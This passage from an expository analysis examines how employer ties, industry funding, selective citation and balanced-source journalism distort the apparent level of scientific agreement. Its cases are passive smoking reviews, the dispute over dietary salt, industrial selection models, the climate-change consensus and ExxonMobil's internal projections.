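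The idea that employers matter most where evidence is thin is therefore plausible and fits the available data, but nobody in this field has tested it directly. It also has an important exception, because more evidence reduces disagreement only if people agree on what it means. Toxicologists disagreed about whether cancer in animals was strong evidence about humans, and more positive tests on mice would do little to persuade someone who thinks such tests routinely give false alarms.

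### What outsiders heard

An outsider who asked about thresholds would have heard one answer from most industry scientists and the opposite answer from most government scientists. We cannot tell from Lynn's interviews which answer was closer to the consensus among all scientists in the field, because the interviews covered roughly similar numbers at each kind of employer, regardless of how many scientists worked there.

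News that a chemical had caused cancer in animals probably made experts seem more united about the risk to humans than they were. In Canada, 82% of the public thought such evidence made it reasonably certain that the chemical would cause cancer in humans, but only 51% of the toxicologists agreed.

The split between industry and government scientists also complicated proposals to leave such questions to scientists. In 1983 the American Industrial Health Council, which more than 90 companies and trade associations had formed in response to OSHA's proposal, called for a central board of scientists to review regulators' risk assessments. A congressman introduced a bill to create the board but withdrew it the following year after criticism from environmental groups, professional organisations and prominent scientists. On Lynn's figures, believers in thresholds would have held nine or ten seats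 on a board of 12 drawn at random from industry, a clear majority, but only four or five on one drawn from government.

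## Passive smoking and dietary salt: separate literatures on one question

Surveys show how toxicologists' opinions differ by employer, but doctors, regulators and journalists seldom see them. They learn what scientists think from published papers, especially reviews of other people's studies. These can misrepresent scientific opinion because some scientists publish far more than others and reviewers choose which studies to discuss. Reviews of second-hand smoke divided largely according to whether their authors had links to tobacco companies. Research on dietary salt has been almost as persistently divided, although no industry played a comparable part.

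### Reviews of passive smoking

In 1986 the US Surgeon General concluded that passive smoking causes lung cancer in non-smokers, but reviews that found no harm kept appearing for years. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California studied this disagreement in a 1998 paper for the medical journal JAMA, called *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*. They searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings, and found 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995.

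Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were testing. The assessors and either Barnes or Bero also classified each review's conclusion. Barnes and Bero counted authors as tied to the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored.

Of the 106 reviews, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with industry ties wrote 29 of those 39 (74%). Authors with ties wrote 31 reviews, of which 29 (94%) found no harm, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

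Barnes and Bero then controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Industry ties were the only factor associated with finding no harm, with an odds ratio of 88.4. A BMJ news item, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reported this as "88 times more likely", which is wrong because 94% is only about seven times 13%. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the rest, a ratio of about 94 before the adjustments. The 95% confidence interval ran from 16 to 477 because only two reviews by authors with ties found harm, but even an odds ratio of 16 is a very large difference.

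Authors with industry ties made scientific agreement look weaker than it was. More than a third of the 106 reviews denied any harm, but only about one in eight of the reviews by authors without known industry ties did. Readers had little chance to correct for this, since three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, according to the BMJ item. Some of the ten sceptical authors without known ties may therefore have had ties that Barnes and Bero did not know about.

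Barnes and Bero did not record what the authors believed before their first contact with the industry. Tobacco companies may have paid people to change their conclusions, or invited people who already doubted the danger to their symposia. Either would produce a very large odds ratio.

### Two camps in the research on salt

Salt contains sodium, which raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure causes heart attacks and strokes. Supporters of population-wide salt reduction conclude that almost everyone should eat less salt. Sceptics reply that very low intakes may carry their own risks, and that only people who eat a lot of salt or have high blood pressure clearly benefit from cutting back.

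Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, examined how this disagreement had lasted for decades. They collected 269 reports, published between 1978 and 2014, on whether sodium intake affects heart disease, stroke or death. Two of the researchers classified each report by whether its conclusion supported the idea that cutting salt across a whole population improves health. Overall, 54% supported it, 33% contradicted it and 13% were inconclusive, but these shares depended heavily on the type of report.

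| Type of report | Supportive | Contradictory | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary studies | 27 | 34 | 7 |
| Systematic reviews | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Guidelines | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Comments, letters and other reviews | 106 | 51 | 19 |

Half of the primary study reports contradicted the idea and 40% supported it. The overall majority in favour came from the commentary, where supporters outnumbered opponents two to one. No guideline opposed salt reduction, so a doctor who read only guidelines would have thought experts were more united than the research papers suggest. However, these counts weight weak and strong studies equally, and guideline committees may have had good reasons to trust some studies more than others.

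Each camp also preferred to cite its own work. Trinquart and colleagues found that the odds of one report citing another were 1.51 times higher if the two had reached the same conclusion, after adjusting for the type of report, its date and its journal. A report with a 15% chance of citing a given paper with a different conclusion would have about a 21% chance of citing a similar paper that agreed with it. The preference is clear, though some of it comes from authors citing themselves. The camps were far from ignoring each other, but some citations of the other camp will have been attacks.

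The division was sharper in co-authorship. Trinquart and colleagues identified 643 authors and classified 337 as supportive, 178 as contradictory and 128 as inconclusive. Their index of collaboration implies that about one in six co-authorships linked people from different groups, compared with roughly six in ten if authors had paired up at random. The method creates part of this gap, because the researchers classified authors by the reports they had signed, so two people whose only report was one they wrote together share a label. Giving each author one label also hides anyone who had written on both sides. In each of the two opposing camps, about a quarter of the authors produced three-quarters of the reports.

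The ten systematic reviews on salt drew on largely different evidence, even though setting rules in advance for finding and choosing studies ought to prevent this. Together they used 48 primary studies. If one review included a study, the chance that another did too was only 27%, and for randomised trials it was 15%. Earlier reviews could not include later studies, but each review covered only 12% to 48% of the eligible studies already published.

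Reviews that supported salt reduction included 44% of the supportive studies, while other reviews included 23%. Reviews that opposed it included 42% of the contradictory studies, while others included 14%. Reviewers may have chosen studies that suited their views, but a review that happens to include more supportive studies will also tend to reach a supportive conclusion, even if the reviewers chose them without looking at the results.

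Some reviewers also asked different questions. About a sixth of the 48 studies concerned patients with heart failure, for whom the evidence on salt restriction is still mixed. According to a recent review, *Safety and Efficacy of Salt Restriction Across the Spectrum of Heart Failure*, some studies suggest that strict limits on sodium increase deaths among these patients. A reviewer who includes them may well judge salt reduction less favourably than one who considers only healthy people.

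Trinquart and colleagues did not record who funded the reports. Salt producers and food manufacturers have a stake in the answer, so they could not rule out that money played some part. The researchers drew attention to long-held beliefs, which they thought had received much less scrutiny than financial interests.

The journal published replies alongside the analysis. Neal (2016) defended salt reduction and wrote that the evidence "raises important questions about the reasoning skills of the non-believers". The interest Neal declared was chairing the Australian division of World Action on Salt and Health, a campaign group. Ioannidis (2016) pointed out that believers in the benefits of beta-carotene had kept citing the original claim without mentioning the randomised trials that contradicted it. Two camps can therefore persist even when the evidence strongly favours one of them.

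### The salt dispute in 2025 and 2026

The two camps in the "salt wars" disagree about a narrow question, whether people who eat close to the world average of 3,600 to 4,000 milligrams of sodium a day would be healthier if they ate less. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends less than 2,000 milligrams. According to *Sodium and health* (Cook, 2020), both camps accept that cutting sodium lowers blood pressure, at least in people whose pressure is already high, and that intakes above about 5,000 milligrams a day are harmful.

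Much of the dispute over salt depends on how to measure people's intake. The most accurate practical method is to collect all of a person's urine for 24 hours on several different days. Many large studies instead take a single "spot" sample and estimate the daily total with a formula, which tends to overestimate low intakes and underestimate high ones. Several of these studies, including the very large PURE study, found a J-shaped curve, with more heart disease at both low and high intakes. One of the PURE researchers, quoted by Medical Brief, said there was "no convincing evidence" that people with average intakes needed to cut down.

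Sick people may also eat less, or follow a doctor's advice to avoid salt, which would make a low intake look dangerous when the illness came first. Studies with repeated 24-hour collections tend to find that risk rises fairly steadily with sodium, according to a June 2026 review, *Pathophysiological Mechanisms and Clinical Controversies of Sodium-Induced Hypertension*. This is a good reason to doubt the J-shaped curve. But as Cook notes, few people in Western studies eat very little salt, so even careful measurement provides little evidence about the lowest intakes.

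Yang, Vernooij and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of sodium intake on blood pressure, mortality and major cardiovascular events*, assessed 56 systematic reviews and concluded that eating less sodium probably helps prevent major cardiovascular events. Official advice still favours eating less sodium. Australia and New Zealand are reviewing their target of 2,000 milligrams a day, partly because targets differ between countries. NHMRC's *Evidence Summary Report* for that review describes excess sodium as strongly associated with high blood pressure.

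The most important large trial did not settle the matter because it tested two changes at once. Researchers gave people in some of 600 Chinese villages a salt in which potassium chloride replaced a quarter of the sodium chloride. *Lifestyle Changes for the Treatment of Hypertension* reports that, among 20,995 people at high risk, the new salt reduced strokes by 14%, major cardiovascular events by 13% and deaths by 12% over about five years. But potassium also lowers blood pressure. Cappuccio (2025), a prominent supporter of salt reduction, nonetheless argues in *World Hypertension League perspective on public health initiatives* that the benefit in such trials came mainly from the extra potassium, because sodium intake fell little or not at all.

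In January 2025 the WHO's *Use of lower-sodium salt substitutes* recommended these substitutes, but only conditionally, because the WHO judged the overall certainty of the evidence to be low, according to a summary by the George Institute (2025). News readers may have formed a more confident impression. Euronews' *Healthier salt could prevent millions of deaths from heart disease and stroke* (2026) reported an estimate that switching to potassium-enriched salt could prevent almost three million deaths a year. If Cappuccio is right, that figure mostly concerns potassium and helps little in deciding who is right about sodium.

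The camps still accuse each other of choosing their evidence. In a May 2026 letter, *Dietary sodium reduction*, Campbell, Guichon and Cappuccio (2026) replied to a sceptical article by three other researchers and objected to its "selective citation". Apart from the article it criticises, the letter has four numbered references, and at least one of Campbell, Guichon and Cappuccio helped write each of them. The objection may still be fair, because those references summarise trials and studies by many other people, but a reader who looked them up would first find work by the same small group of experts.

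Researchers from different sides have tried to agree on a decisive test. A group nicknamed the Jackson 6, according to The Hospitalist, proposed a randomised trial in American prisons, where kitchens could control how much salt prisoners ate. Cook lists the difficulties, including the ethics of experimenting on prisoners and the problem of following them for years.

### How funding can shift a literature without changing anyone

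Salt researchers formed camps without one dominant sponsor. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) examines industrial selection, the process by which a sponsor can bias a field whose members already differ, even without corrupting any of them.

Suppose 50% of patients recover without a certain drug and 45% recover with it, so the drug does slight harm. Ten researchers each test it on 100 patients a year. Eight use a strict measure of recovery and find the true figure of 45%. The other two honestly prefer a quicker measure that makes the drug look better, and they find 60%. All ten agree that 50% of untreated patients recover. Their combined results give a recovery rate of 48% with the drug, so they correctly conclude that patients are better off without it.

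The drug's maker now pays for the two researchers with the quicker measure to test 300 extra patients each. Together they supply half of all the data, and the combined figure rises to 52.5%, which makes the drug look helpful. New researchers learn their methods from people already in the field, more often from those who publish most, so the funding raises a newcomer's chance of learning the quicker measure from 20% to 50%. Suppose that by the time all ten original researchers have retired, five of their replacements use it, and the company funds those five as well.

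| Stage | Researchers using the strict measure | Researchers using the quicker measure | Combined recovery rate with the drug | Chance that a newcomer learns the quicker measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding | 8, with 100 patients each | 2, with 100 patients each | 48% | 20% |
| Funding begins | 8, with 100 patients each | 2, with 400 patients each | 52.5% | 50% |
| A generation later | 5, with 100 patients each | 5, with 400 patients each | 57% | 80% |

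Nobody took a bribe, faked a result or switched methods. People may change their minds about the drug, but only because they follow the published evidence.

Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers whose methods differed slightly. Each researcher tested whichever option currently looked better, then updated their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues. The company funded anyone whose method overstated the drug's success rate by more than a set amount. The more it spent, the less often the researchers settled on the better option. If all the researchers used the same method, the company had nobody to select, so its money had no effect.

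Public grants could make matters worse, because a public agency that funded the most productive researchers often picked those whom the company had already made productive. Public money helped only when the agency ignored the work that the company had paid for.

The model is based on a dispute among cardiologists in the late 1970s over how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A group around Bernard Lown at Harvard wanted to measure whether patients lived longer, which takes years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks. Companies funded the second approach, and it became standard. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

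Holman and Bruner compare papers from 1978 and 1986 to argue that Morganroth used the same methods before and after the industry funding. Winkle's experience also fits the model, because the companies cancelled the contracts after Winkle identified a potentially deadly side effect and began stricter tests.

### What the model leaves out

Holman and Bruner assumed that the company knows in advance what results each researcher's method will produce. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no sponsor knows this. In their model, the company learns by trial and error, funding scientists and then favouring those who produce welcome results. They expected this to weaken the effect, but the company could still prevent, and sometimes reverse, agreement on the truth if methods varied enough. When a second funder supported scientists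 at random, the company needed much more variety in methods to succeed.

Other assumptions matter at least as much. The researchers in Holman and Bruner's model never argue about whose method is better, and they never run a study that would settle it. Real cardiologists eventually did both, and many who had received industry money helped lead the 1989 trial. Regulators can also insist on particular methods. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that drug approval rules limit companies' influence because they leave less variety to exploit. Neither model uses measurements from a real field, so they show that industrial selection can happen but not how much of any literature it explains.

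Industrial selection and corruption predict the same link between funding and conclusions, and they can occur together. The best way to tell them apart is to look at what researchers did before their first grant. Under industrial selection, they already used the methods that suit the sponsor, and they keep using them if the money stops. If the money corrupts them, their methods or conclusions should shift after it arrives. Comparing funded and unfunded researchers who use the same method would also help. More favourable results for the sponsor from the funded group would point to corruption, since selection predicts similar results from both. Company records could show directly whether managers suppressed a study or rewrote its conclusion.

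Standard quality checks are less useful here. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto note that industry-sponsored medical studies favour their sponsors more often than independent ones do, yet score at least as well on methodological quality. That is evidence against widespread sloppiness or crude fraud, but a sponsor can also get a favourable answer from well-run studies by choosing a weak comparison treatment or by not publishing unfavourable results.

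Nobody has applied the before-and-after test to the 31 passive smoking reviews by authors with tobacco ties. The test would require finding what each author had written about passive smoking before the industry's first payment or invitation. Some may have written nothing on the subject by then, because companies can recruit people from outside a field as well as promote those already in it.

A similar process can operate without a company, since anyone who controls grants or journal space can favour one method over another. The 2026 letter by Campbell and colleagues cites a policy statement in which the World Hypertension League and two other organisations urge researchers, funders and journals not to conduct, fund or publish studies that use spot urine samples to link individuals' salt intake to their health. Many of the studies that find a J-shaped curve use such samples, so if funders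 and journals comply, fewer like them will appear and the literature will look more united. The evidence on measurement suggests that this would remove more false findings than true ones, but later readers would find it hard to tell how much of the agreement came from better data and how much from the restriction.

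## Climate science: think tanks, oil companies and the gap between actual and perceived agreement

Salt researchers split into two camps, each large enough to sustain its own literature. In climate science, nearly all specialists agree that humans are warming the climate. The few who disagree have had far more influence through books, think tanks and the media than within the field, and the public has underestimated how much the specialists agree.

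### Counting papers and people

The best-known figure for agreement about the cause of global warming, 97%, comes partly from a count of papers. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) classified the abstracts of 11,944 papers from 1991 to 2011 that matched the topics "global climate change" or "global warming" by what each implied about the cause. Of these, 32.6% endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% expressed no position.

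The 97% is therefore the share that endorsed the consensus among the third of abstracts that took a position. People who quote the figure often leave out this condition. An abstract may not mention the consensus even if its authors accept it, just as a paper on treating malaria may not mention that mosquitoes spread it. Cook and colleagues also invited the papers' authors to rate their own work. The authors rated a smaller share of papers as taking no position, perhaps because they knew what the rest of each paper said, and 97.2% of the papers they rated as taking a position endorsed the consensus.

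In *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), the economist Richard Tol objected that Cook and colleagues had not tested whether some raters differed systematically from others, had left many abstracts unaccounted for, and had not explained how they kept the ratings independent. These objections to the method are reasonable, but they could hardly reverse the result. The published percentages imply about 3,900 endorsements and 80 rejections. The share of endorsements would fall below 90% only if the raters had missed more than 300 rejections among the abstracts they classed as having no position. Tol has also written that there is very little reason to doubt the consensus.

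Surveys of scientists measure actual consensus better than counts of papers do. In a 2009 survey by Doran and Zimmerman, 97% of climate scientists actively publishing on the subject agreed that humans were significantly raising global temperatures. In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) report that the survey covered about 3,000 earth scientists and that agreement was highest among the most expert climatologists. They also cite a study in which the 2–3% of researchers who were unconvinced had much less standing in the climate literature than the rest.

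Sorting could explain some of this agreement, because a student who thinks climate science is worthless is unlikely to become a climatologist. A survey of climatologists cannot rule this out, even if all of them reply.

Lynas et al. (2021) updated the count of papers in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*. They drew a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four sceptical of human-caused warming. A second search, using keywords typical of sceptical papers, found 28.

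Their figure of more than 99% is not directly comparable with the earlier 97%, because it is a share of all papers, including those that took no position. By that standard, the earlier figure would be 99.3%, the share of abstracts that did not reject human-caused warming. A fairer comparison is the share of sceptical papers, which was about seven in 1,000 in the first count and just over one in 1,000 in the second.

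All these studies measure agreement about the cause of the warming, not about how much harm it will do or how governments should respond. Two scientists in the 97% may want opposite climate policies.

### What the public thinks scientists believe

The *Consensus Handbook* reports that the public's average guess at the level of scientific agreement is about 67%, which is some 30 percentage points too low. Surveys cited on a conference poster by Cook and colleagues found that in 2012, 57% of Americans either disagreed or did not know that most scientists think global warming is happening.

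In a spring 2026 survey, about one in five Americans thought there was a lot of disagreement among scientists about whether global warming is happening, according to NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026). Comparing this figure with the one from 2012 does not show how much public understanding has improved, because the 2012 figure includes people who did not know what scientists think. The 2026 question is also easy, since it asks only whether the planet is warming and not why.

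Americans' own views are much more divided than scientists'. George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a report on the same survey, found that 68% think global warming is happening, 16% think it is not and 16% don't know. About six in ten understood that human activity is mostly responsible. The Pew Research Center, which asked people to choose from three statements, found a smaller share in May 2026. According to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026), 48% said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity and 22% said mostly because of natural patterns. Pew also found that the share who blame human activity had hardly changed in ten years, during which sceptical papers almost disappeared from the journals.

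### Sceptical books and conservative think tanks

If fewer than one paper in a hundred rejected human-caused warming, the public must have heard the doubts somewhere else. Books are one possible source, since they don't have to pass peer review.

Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman (2008), in *The organisation of denial*, examined 141 English-language books from 1972 to 2005 that denied the seriousness of environmental problems, including climate change. More than 92% of the books had links to conservative think tanks. Most had appeared in the United States since 1992, the year of the United Nations' environmental summit in Rio de Janeiro. Of the conservative think tanks that worked on environmental issues, 90% promoted environmental scepticism.

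Jacques and colleagues concluded that scepticism was a tactic of an "elite-driven counter-movement" and had helped weaken American environmental policy. Their figures are good evidence of where the books came from but weaker evidence of motives, because a think tank that opposes regulation will prefer authors who think regulation unnecessary, and those authors may be sincere. The study also looked only at sceptical books, so it cannot show how often books that took environmental problems seriously had links to think tanks or campaign groups.

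Dunlap and Jacques narrowed the subject to climate change in *Climate Change Denial Books and Conservative Think Tanks*, a 2013 study of 108 books published by 2010. They again found a strong link to conservative think tanks, but it was noticeably weaker among the growing number of self-published books. By then, some authors evidently did not need an institution to find or pay them. Columbia Journalism Review reports that four in ten of the books since 2000 came from authors outside the United States. Dunlap and Jacques took this as a sign that American conservatives had helped to spread climate change denial abroad.

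Dunlap and Jacques credit a small group of mostly American contrarians, usually with doctorates in natural science and links to think tanks, with making climate scepticism respectable among conservatives. Three of them, Frederick Seitz, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, had founded the conservative George C. Marshall Institute. They presumably held conservative views before they founded it, so selection explains their politics better than influence does, though their views on climate may have come later.

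For most of the authors, nobody has compared what they believed before and after their first contact with a think tank, so it is unclear how many doubters the think tanks created and how many they only found and promoted. Either way, a few scientists could supply doubts for many books. In 2025, the US government gave several dissenting researchers an official platform by appointing them to an Energy Department panel.

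### How often the media mentioned each side

Petersen and colleagues measured how much media attention contrarians received. They compiled a list of 386 contrarians who had given a keynote at a climate conference held by the Heartland Institute (a free-market think tank), been a lead author on a 2015 report that challenged mainstream climate science, or been profiled by DeSmog, a project that documents climate disinformation. For comparison, they took the 386 most cited scientists from about 200,000 research papers on climate change. They then searched about 100,000 English-language media articles for all 772 names.

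Only 224 of the contrarians had any papers in the research database, and the others included politicians and business people. Petersen and colleagues therefore also compared the 224 published contrarians with the 224 most cited scientists, and repeated both comparisons for 30 mainstream outlets.

| People compared | Media | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
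| All 386 in each group | All sources | 26,072 | 17,530 | 49% more for contrarians |
| All 386 in each group | 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 | 1% more for contrarians |
| 224 published people in each group | All sources | 16,670 | 15,896 | 5% more for contrarians |
| 224 published people in each group | 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 | 38% more for scientists |

Petersen and colleagues give the third difference as 1%, but their totals give about 5%. Their summary reports the 49% in the first row, which depends heavily on blogs, minor news sites and people who were not researchers. In mainstream outlets, eminent scientists appeared more often than contrarians who had published research, but the lead was small given that the scientists' papers had 7.6 times as many citations.

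The list includes conference speakers and people with DeSmog profiles largely because they speak in public, whereas it includes the scientists because other scientists cite them. Many excellent researchers never talk to a journalist, so we would expect the public speakers to appear in the media more often even if coverage were fair. The list also treats people who deny that the planet is warming the same as people who accept the warming but doubt that it will do much harm. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that they did not fully account for the mix of professions.

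Comparing groups of equal size creates another problem, which they also acknowledge. Suppose there are 100 contrarians and 10,000 climate scientists, and journalists quote one person from each side in each of 1,000 articles, spreading the quotations evenly within each side. The 100 contrarians will appear in all 1,000 articles, but any 100 of the scientists will appear in only about ten. A comparison of equal groups would then suggest that contrarians got 100 times as much attention, although both sides got the same amount. Equal space would still be far too much for 1% of the experts, but the comparison exaggerates how much attention they got.

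An article can also mention a contrarian in order to criticise them. Petersen and colleagues read 2,256 articles from six large American and British news organisations to see how journalists used their sources. Most often the articles mentioned people without quoting them, and they seldom quoted contrarians on scientific points. Only about 7% of articles named both a listed contrarian and a listed scientist (12% at the Wall Street Journal). The share that included both sides is probably higher, because journalists could have quoted people who were on neither list.

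### Research that only one party cites

Think tanks on both the left and the right also cite published research, so their readers might still see the same evidence. Furnas, LaPira and Wang tested this in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), using American policy documents on all subjects, not only climate. The 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning contained about 424,000 references to scientific papers.

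Only 5% to 6% of the cited papers were cited by both parties. A paper with just one citation cannot be cited by both, so Furnas and colleagues estimated how much overlap there would be if party made no difference to which papers people cited. They shuffled the citations at random, keeping each party's total and each paper's total the same, and found an overlap of 12% to 13%.

The gap was clearer among papers with at least two citations, where overlap was possible. In Congress, 31.1% of these papers had been cited by both parties, compared with 58.7% in the shuffled data. Among think tanks, the figures were 20.5% and 50.6%. Overlap reached the expected level in Congress only for papers with 14 or more citations, and did not reach it among think tanks at any number of citations.

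Furnas and colleagues also matched documents with nearly identical titles, in case the two sides simply work on different problems. The overlap in citations was still well below what chance would produce. In one pair on the minimum wage, the left-of-centre Urban Institute mostly cited research on who gains from an increase, while the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute mostly cited research on lost jobs. Of the 62 papers they cited, they had one in common. In their rival letters on the minimum wage, economists chose facts in much the same way.

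Each document could quote the research accurately and still give its readers a one-sided idea of it. People who write policy documents usually have a position to defend, and they look for papers about the effects that matter to them. This could make a field look divided even if all its researchers agreed about both the gains and the lost jobs.

The two sides also differed in how often they cited science at all. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite at least one paper as documents from right-leaning ones. Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to do so as Republican-controlled ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited an average of 196 more papers over the next two years. Because this compares each committee with itself, differences in subject matter between committees probably don't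 explain the whole gap.

Distrust of scientists may contribute. In a survey of about 3,500 people involved in policy, such as congressional staff and lobbyists, 96% of Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. Furnas and colleagues add that most American scientists are Democrats and may study questions that interest Democrats, which would leave Republicans with less to cite. Their sample of think tanks leaves out centrist ones, where one might expect more overlap. Their funders included Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, though they have made their data and code public.

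A follow-up paper, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), looked more closely at the papers that both sides cite. These made up 6.7% of nearly 200,000 cited papers, according to Kellogg Insight. Furnas told Northwestern University that Democrats and Republicans cite some of the same economists on tax policy but few of the same sources on climate resilience. A reader who compared a left-leaning and a right-leaning report on climate policy would therefore probably find few shared references, and might conclude that scientists disagree much more than they do.

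### Engineers and geoscientists in Alberta

The oil industry employs many scientists and engineers who are not climate researchers. Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer studied some of them in *Science or Science Fiction?* (2012), which analyses survey responses from 1,077 professional engineers and geoscientists working in Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry. The paper examines how the respondents explained climate change, what they thought of regulation, and why they considered themselves qualified to judge.

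The respondents shared no single industry view, and they supported their positions with different claims to expertise. Many wrote about the subject as a contest between "us" and "them", and some belittled the knowledge or ethics of colleagues who disagreed. Lefsrud and Meyer suggested in *Risk Management Approach Could Motivate Climate Change Action* (2013) that advocates of action might get further by presenting climate change as a business risk. A company can prepare for strict regulation even if its engineers never agree about the science.

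This division does not contradict the 97% figure, because engineers who design pipelines are not climate specialists. But journalists and politicians often call anyone with a technical qualification a scientist, so a survey of this kind can easily make climate specialists look divided.

As with the toxicologists, a single survey cannot show whether selection or influence produced the disagreement.

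### What ExxonMobil's scientists projected

ExxonMobil is a very different case because its own climate researchers largely agreed with those in universities and government. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the company's early forecasts with what later happened. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by scientists at Exxon and, after its 1999 merger with Mobil, ExxonMobil. Twelve of these, dated from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 temperature projections in total. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

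Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain the difference between it and the observed warming. Their main result is that 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on how they were counted. When the researchers compared temperatures over time, ten of the 16 projections passed (63%). When they grouped the projections into 12 sets, one for each graph or table, ten sets passed (83%). A comparison that allowed for errors in the forecasts of carbon dioxide gave 75% by either count.

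A vague forecast can pass this test more easily than a precise one, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast that temperatures would not change. A perfect projection scores 100%. If the no-change forecast is wrong by 0.6°C on average and the projection by 0.2°C, the score is about 67%.

| | ExxonMobil (16 projections) | Universities and government (18 projections) |
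|---|---|---|
| Average projected warming per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |
| Uncertainty in average projected warming | ±21% | ±16% |

Two of the 18 independent projections were also among those that ExxonMobil scientists had reproduced, but leaving these two out made almost no difference.

The agreement is useful evidence about the wider consensus. If climatologists agreed only because people who worry about the environment go into climatology, scientists at an oil company should have reached a different answer. These scientists were not fully independent, since they often worked with academics and used similar models, but they did not find that burning oil was harmless, even though their employer would have benefited from that finding.

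The company's public statements were much more doubtful. A 1988 internal memo proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. Two years later he said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. A 1982 Exxon projection had implied a difference of 1.3°C.

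Company scientists had also estimated when the human contribution to warming would become detectable. The middle estimate, from 11 documents written between 1979 and 1985, was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the United Nations, announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it. In 2004 ExxonMobil still said that uncertainties limited its ability to judge the human role.

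This is selective expression rather than sorting, because the company's scientists did not hold unusual views, though an outsider who knew only its advertisements and speeches would have thought they did. Supran and Oreskes found in an earlier comparison, from 2017, that Exxon's internal documents and the company's scientific papers overwhelmingly accepted human-caused warming, while most of the public communications by Mobil and ExxonMobil promoted doubt.

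ExxonMobil says its critics have accused it falsely. Supran, quoted in Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), called the projections "the nail-in-the-coffin" of that defence. Supran and Oreskes are not neutral in the dispute. They disclose in their paper that both have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in companies that deny climate change.

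ExxonMobil did not keep all its research secret. Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers, which any climate scientist could have read. Raymond and Tillerson may also have sincerely doubted what their scientists told them. But the company still told the public something different from what its researchers had found, and few of the people who saw its advertisements would have read its journal articles.

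### One expert from each side

Koehler's experiments with film critics and economists showed that quoting one expert from each side can make people underestimate agreement, even when they have seen the exact count of experts on each side. In the film experiments, participants estimated the overall scores of ten unnamed films. Critics had almost universally praised five of the films and disagreed about the other five.

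In two versions of the experiment, reading extracts from the best and worst reviews blurred the distinction between the two kinds of film by a fairly small amount, about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was 0.59 standard deviations in a third version, where participants had to rate each extract and so could not skip it. Other participants in that version read two typical reviews instead, and they perceived more agreement among the critics than participants who saw only the counts. The problem therefore came from choosing two extreme comments, not just from including comments.

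Koehler then used real answers from the University of Chicago's panel of economists. Each of about 400 participants saw one of four statements, two on which the economists were nearly unanimous and two on which they were divided. For example, 93% of the economists agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars, while 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Showing participants a comment from each side clearly reduced perceived agreement on the two nearly unanimous statements but made little difference on the two divided ones.

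The result was less clear when participants predicted how many of 20 additional economists would agree with the statement. The comments again weakened the distinction between divided and nearly unanimous questions, but the effect could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). Some participants may have known roughly how many economists were on each side and still come away with a general sense of conflict. Participants were also more willing to say that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy when the first comment they read came from the majority side.

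Koehler suggests several explanations. People may not take into account that someone picked the dissenting comment because it was unusual. Seeing two positions may make them think opinion is evenly split, or the conflict itself may make them feel uncertain. The experiments do not show which of these explanations is right.

The studies also did not test beliefs about climate science. Koehler had climate change in mind at the start, but told the University of Waterloo that the studies ended up being about films and economics. People with strong political opinions about climate change might dismiss a lone dissenter more easily, or welcome one.

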